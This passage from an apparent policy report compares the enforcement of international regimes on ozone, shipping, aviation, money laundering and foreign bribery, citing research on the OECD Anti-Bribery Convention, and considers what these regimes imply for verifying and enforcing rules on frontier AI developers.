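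In 2010 the convention's members began a stricter round of reviews. Of the firms from member countries that entered Vietnam before then, 30% had paid a bribe, compared with about 22% of those that entered later. Among firms from non-member countries, the share rose from 21% to 27%. After adjusting for differences such as industry and size, Jensen and Malesky estimate that bribery by members' firms fell by 19.3 percentage points relative to bribery by non-members' firms.

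Most of that figure comes from the increase among non-members. The calculation assumes that bribery by members' firms would have risen as much without the convention. If the convention caused some of the rise among non-members, the estimate exaggerates the convention's benefit.

Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) argue that the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention may have led firms from non-member countries to bribe more, an effect they call "regulatory leakage". In their model, the risk of punishment keeps some members' firms out of a market, which leaves more profit for firms from elsewhere and gives them more reason to bribe their way in. According to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery?*, the increase among non-members' firms was large enough to offset the reduction among members' firms. In an earlier article, Jensen and Malesky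 had called the effect on global bribery an open question, which is still the safer conclusion from a survey in one country. The survey experiment also doesn't count bribes that firms pay through consultants.

Jensen and Malesky conclude that reputation alone can stop bribery from rising, but only punishment reduces it. Relative to non-members, bribery fell by 22.5 points among firms from countries that investigated or punished anyone, and by 13.9 points among firms from countries that did neither. Both estimates have standard errors of 9 or 10 points, so their difference is weak evidence that punishment matters.

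Governments have an incentive not to punish their own exporters. In February 2025 President Trump paused enforcement of the American bribery law, arguing that it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement four months later under narrower guidelines.

### Conditions the regimes shared

The regimes worked best when enforcers could withhold something valuable, see breaches, act in a small group and bear the cost of doing so.

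| | What a violator can lose | What enforcers can see | Who can act | Cost to enforcers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Trade in CFCs | Gases in the air, national data | The main producing countries | Low, since CFCs were a small part of trade |
| **Shipping** | Days at sea | The ship's condition | A group of busy ports | Low, since another ship can take the cargo |
| **Aviation** | New routes | The authority's laws, staff and records | The United States and the EU | Moderate, since passengers have fewer flights |
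| **Money laundering** | Foreign capital | A country's laws and prosecutions | Countries with large banks | Low for governments, higher for banks |
| **Bribery** | Fines and prosecution at home | Prosecutions, but seldom bribes | The exporters' own governments | High, since their exporters may lose contracts |

The burden of enforcing anti-bribery rules falls most heavily on the countries that enforce them, and several countries have done little. Jensen and Malesky cite a finding by Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, that Japan and South Korea conducted almost no investigations and imposed almost no sanctions during the stricter reviews.

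Port inspectors can enforce rules on ships because ships have to keep entering ports to earn money. Governments can similarly withhold chips, cloud computing and customers from an AI firm, but nobody can recall a model once its developer has let people download it. AI inspectors would therefore have to act before release, either at the data centre or, for countries that need foreign chips, through the chip supply.

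Outsiders could detect breaches of the CFC-11 ban because the gas escaped into air that any scientist could sample. They can also detect a large training run fairly easily, but not a firm's internal use of an unreleased model. The bribery reviews suggest a partial solution, which is to check how many cases each government investigates instead of trying to observe every breach. This can reveal a regulator that never investigates, but it can't distinguish a country with no breaches from one whose firms hide them well.

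The United States and China host most frontier developers, so two governments could cover much of the industry. A handful of firms is also easier to cover than 32,000 ships. But the lists and audits have mostly worked on smaller countries. Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because of its size and other unusual features, so their estimate doesn't show what listing China would do. The MAX case also shows the risk of relying on American regulators to judge American developers, even if those regulators know the most about the technology.

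Leakage could be worse in AI than in bribery. Firms from countries outside the anti-bribery agreement gained some extra business in Vietnam, but a single frontier AI firm outside a rule might gain the lead that firms bound by the rule had to give up.

When an industry has few firms, punishing one is more likely to harm the enforcer's own country. A port that detains one ship can use thousands of others, but a country that bans one of four leading AI suppliers may hurt its own hospitals and companies. The FAA's method limits this harm because passengers keep their existing flights while the airline loses its chance to grow. Banning only an AI firm's next models would work the same way. Customers would lose little at first, but the firm could not release new models, which matters most in a race. The EU has no clear power to impose such a ban.

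### Speed and military value

Most of these regimes would be too slow for an 18-month takeoff like the one in Gan's baseline. The bribery convention's stricter reviews began 13 years after governments signed it, and FATF's current round of reviews will take about six years. The Montreal Protocol has a faster mechanism that an AI agreement could copy. If consensus fails, its members can tighten existing limits by a qualified majority vote, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification. China's grounding of the MAX shows that a state can act within a day if it already has the legal power and needs nobody's consent, though China acted only after the second crash.

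AI's military value is the hardest difference to design rules around. The main shipping safety treaty exempts warships, and the aviation treaty exempts military aircraft. Those exemptions do little to weaken the rules for commercial operators, because a freight company gains no advantage from a poorly maintained warship. A frontier model can serve both an army and a company's customers, so a firm could train it under a military exemption and later sell a version of it commercially.

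Governments may also abandon enforcement when a firm matters to national security. In December 2006 Britain stopped investigating whether BAE Systems, its largest defence company, had paid bribes in arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. The other members of the bribery convention criticised Britain's decision but could not reopen the case.
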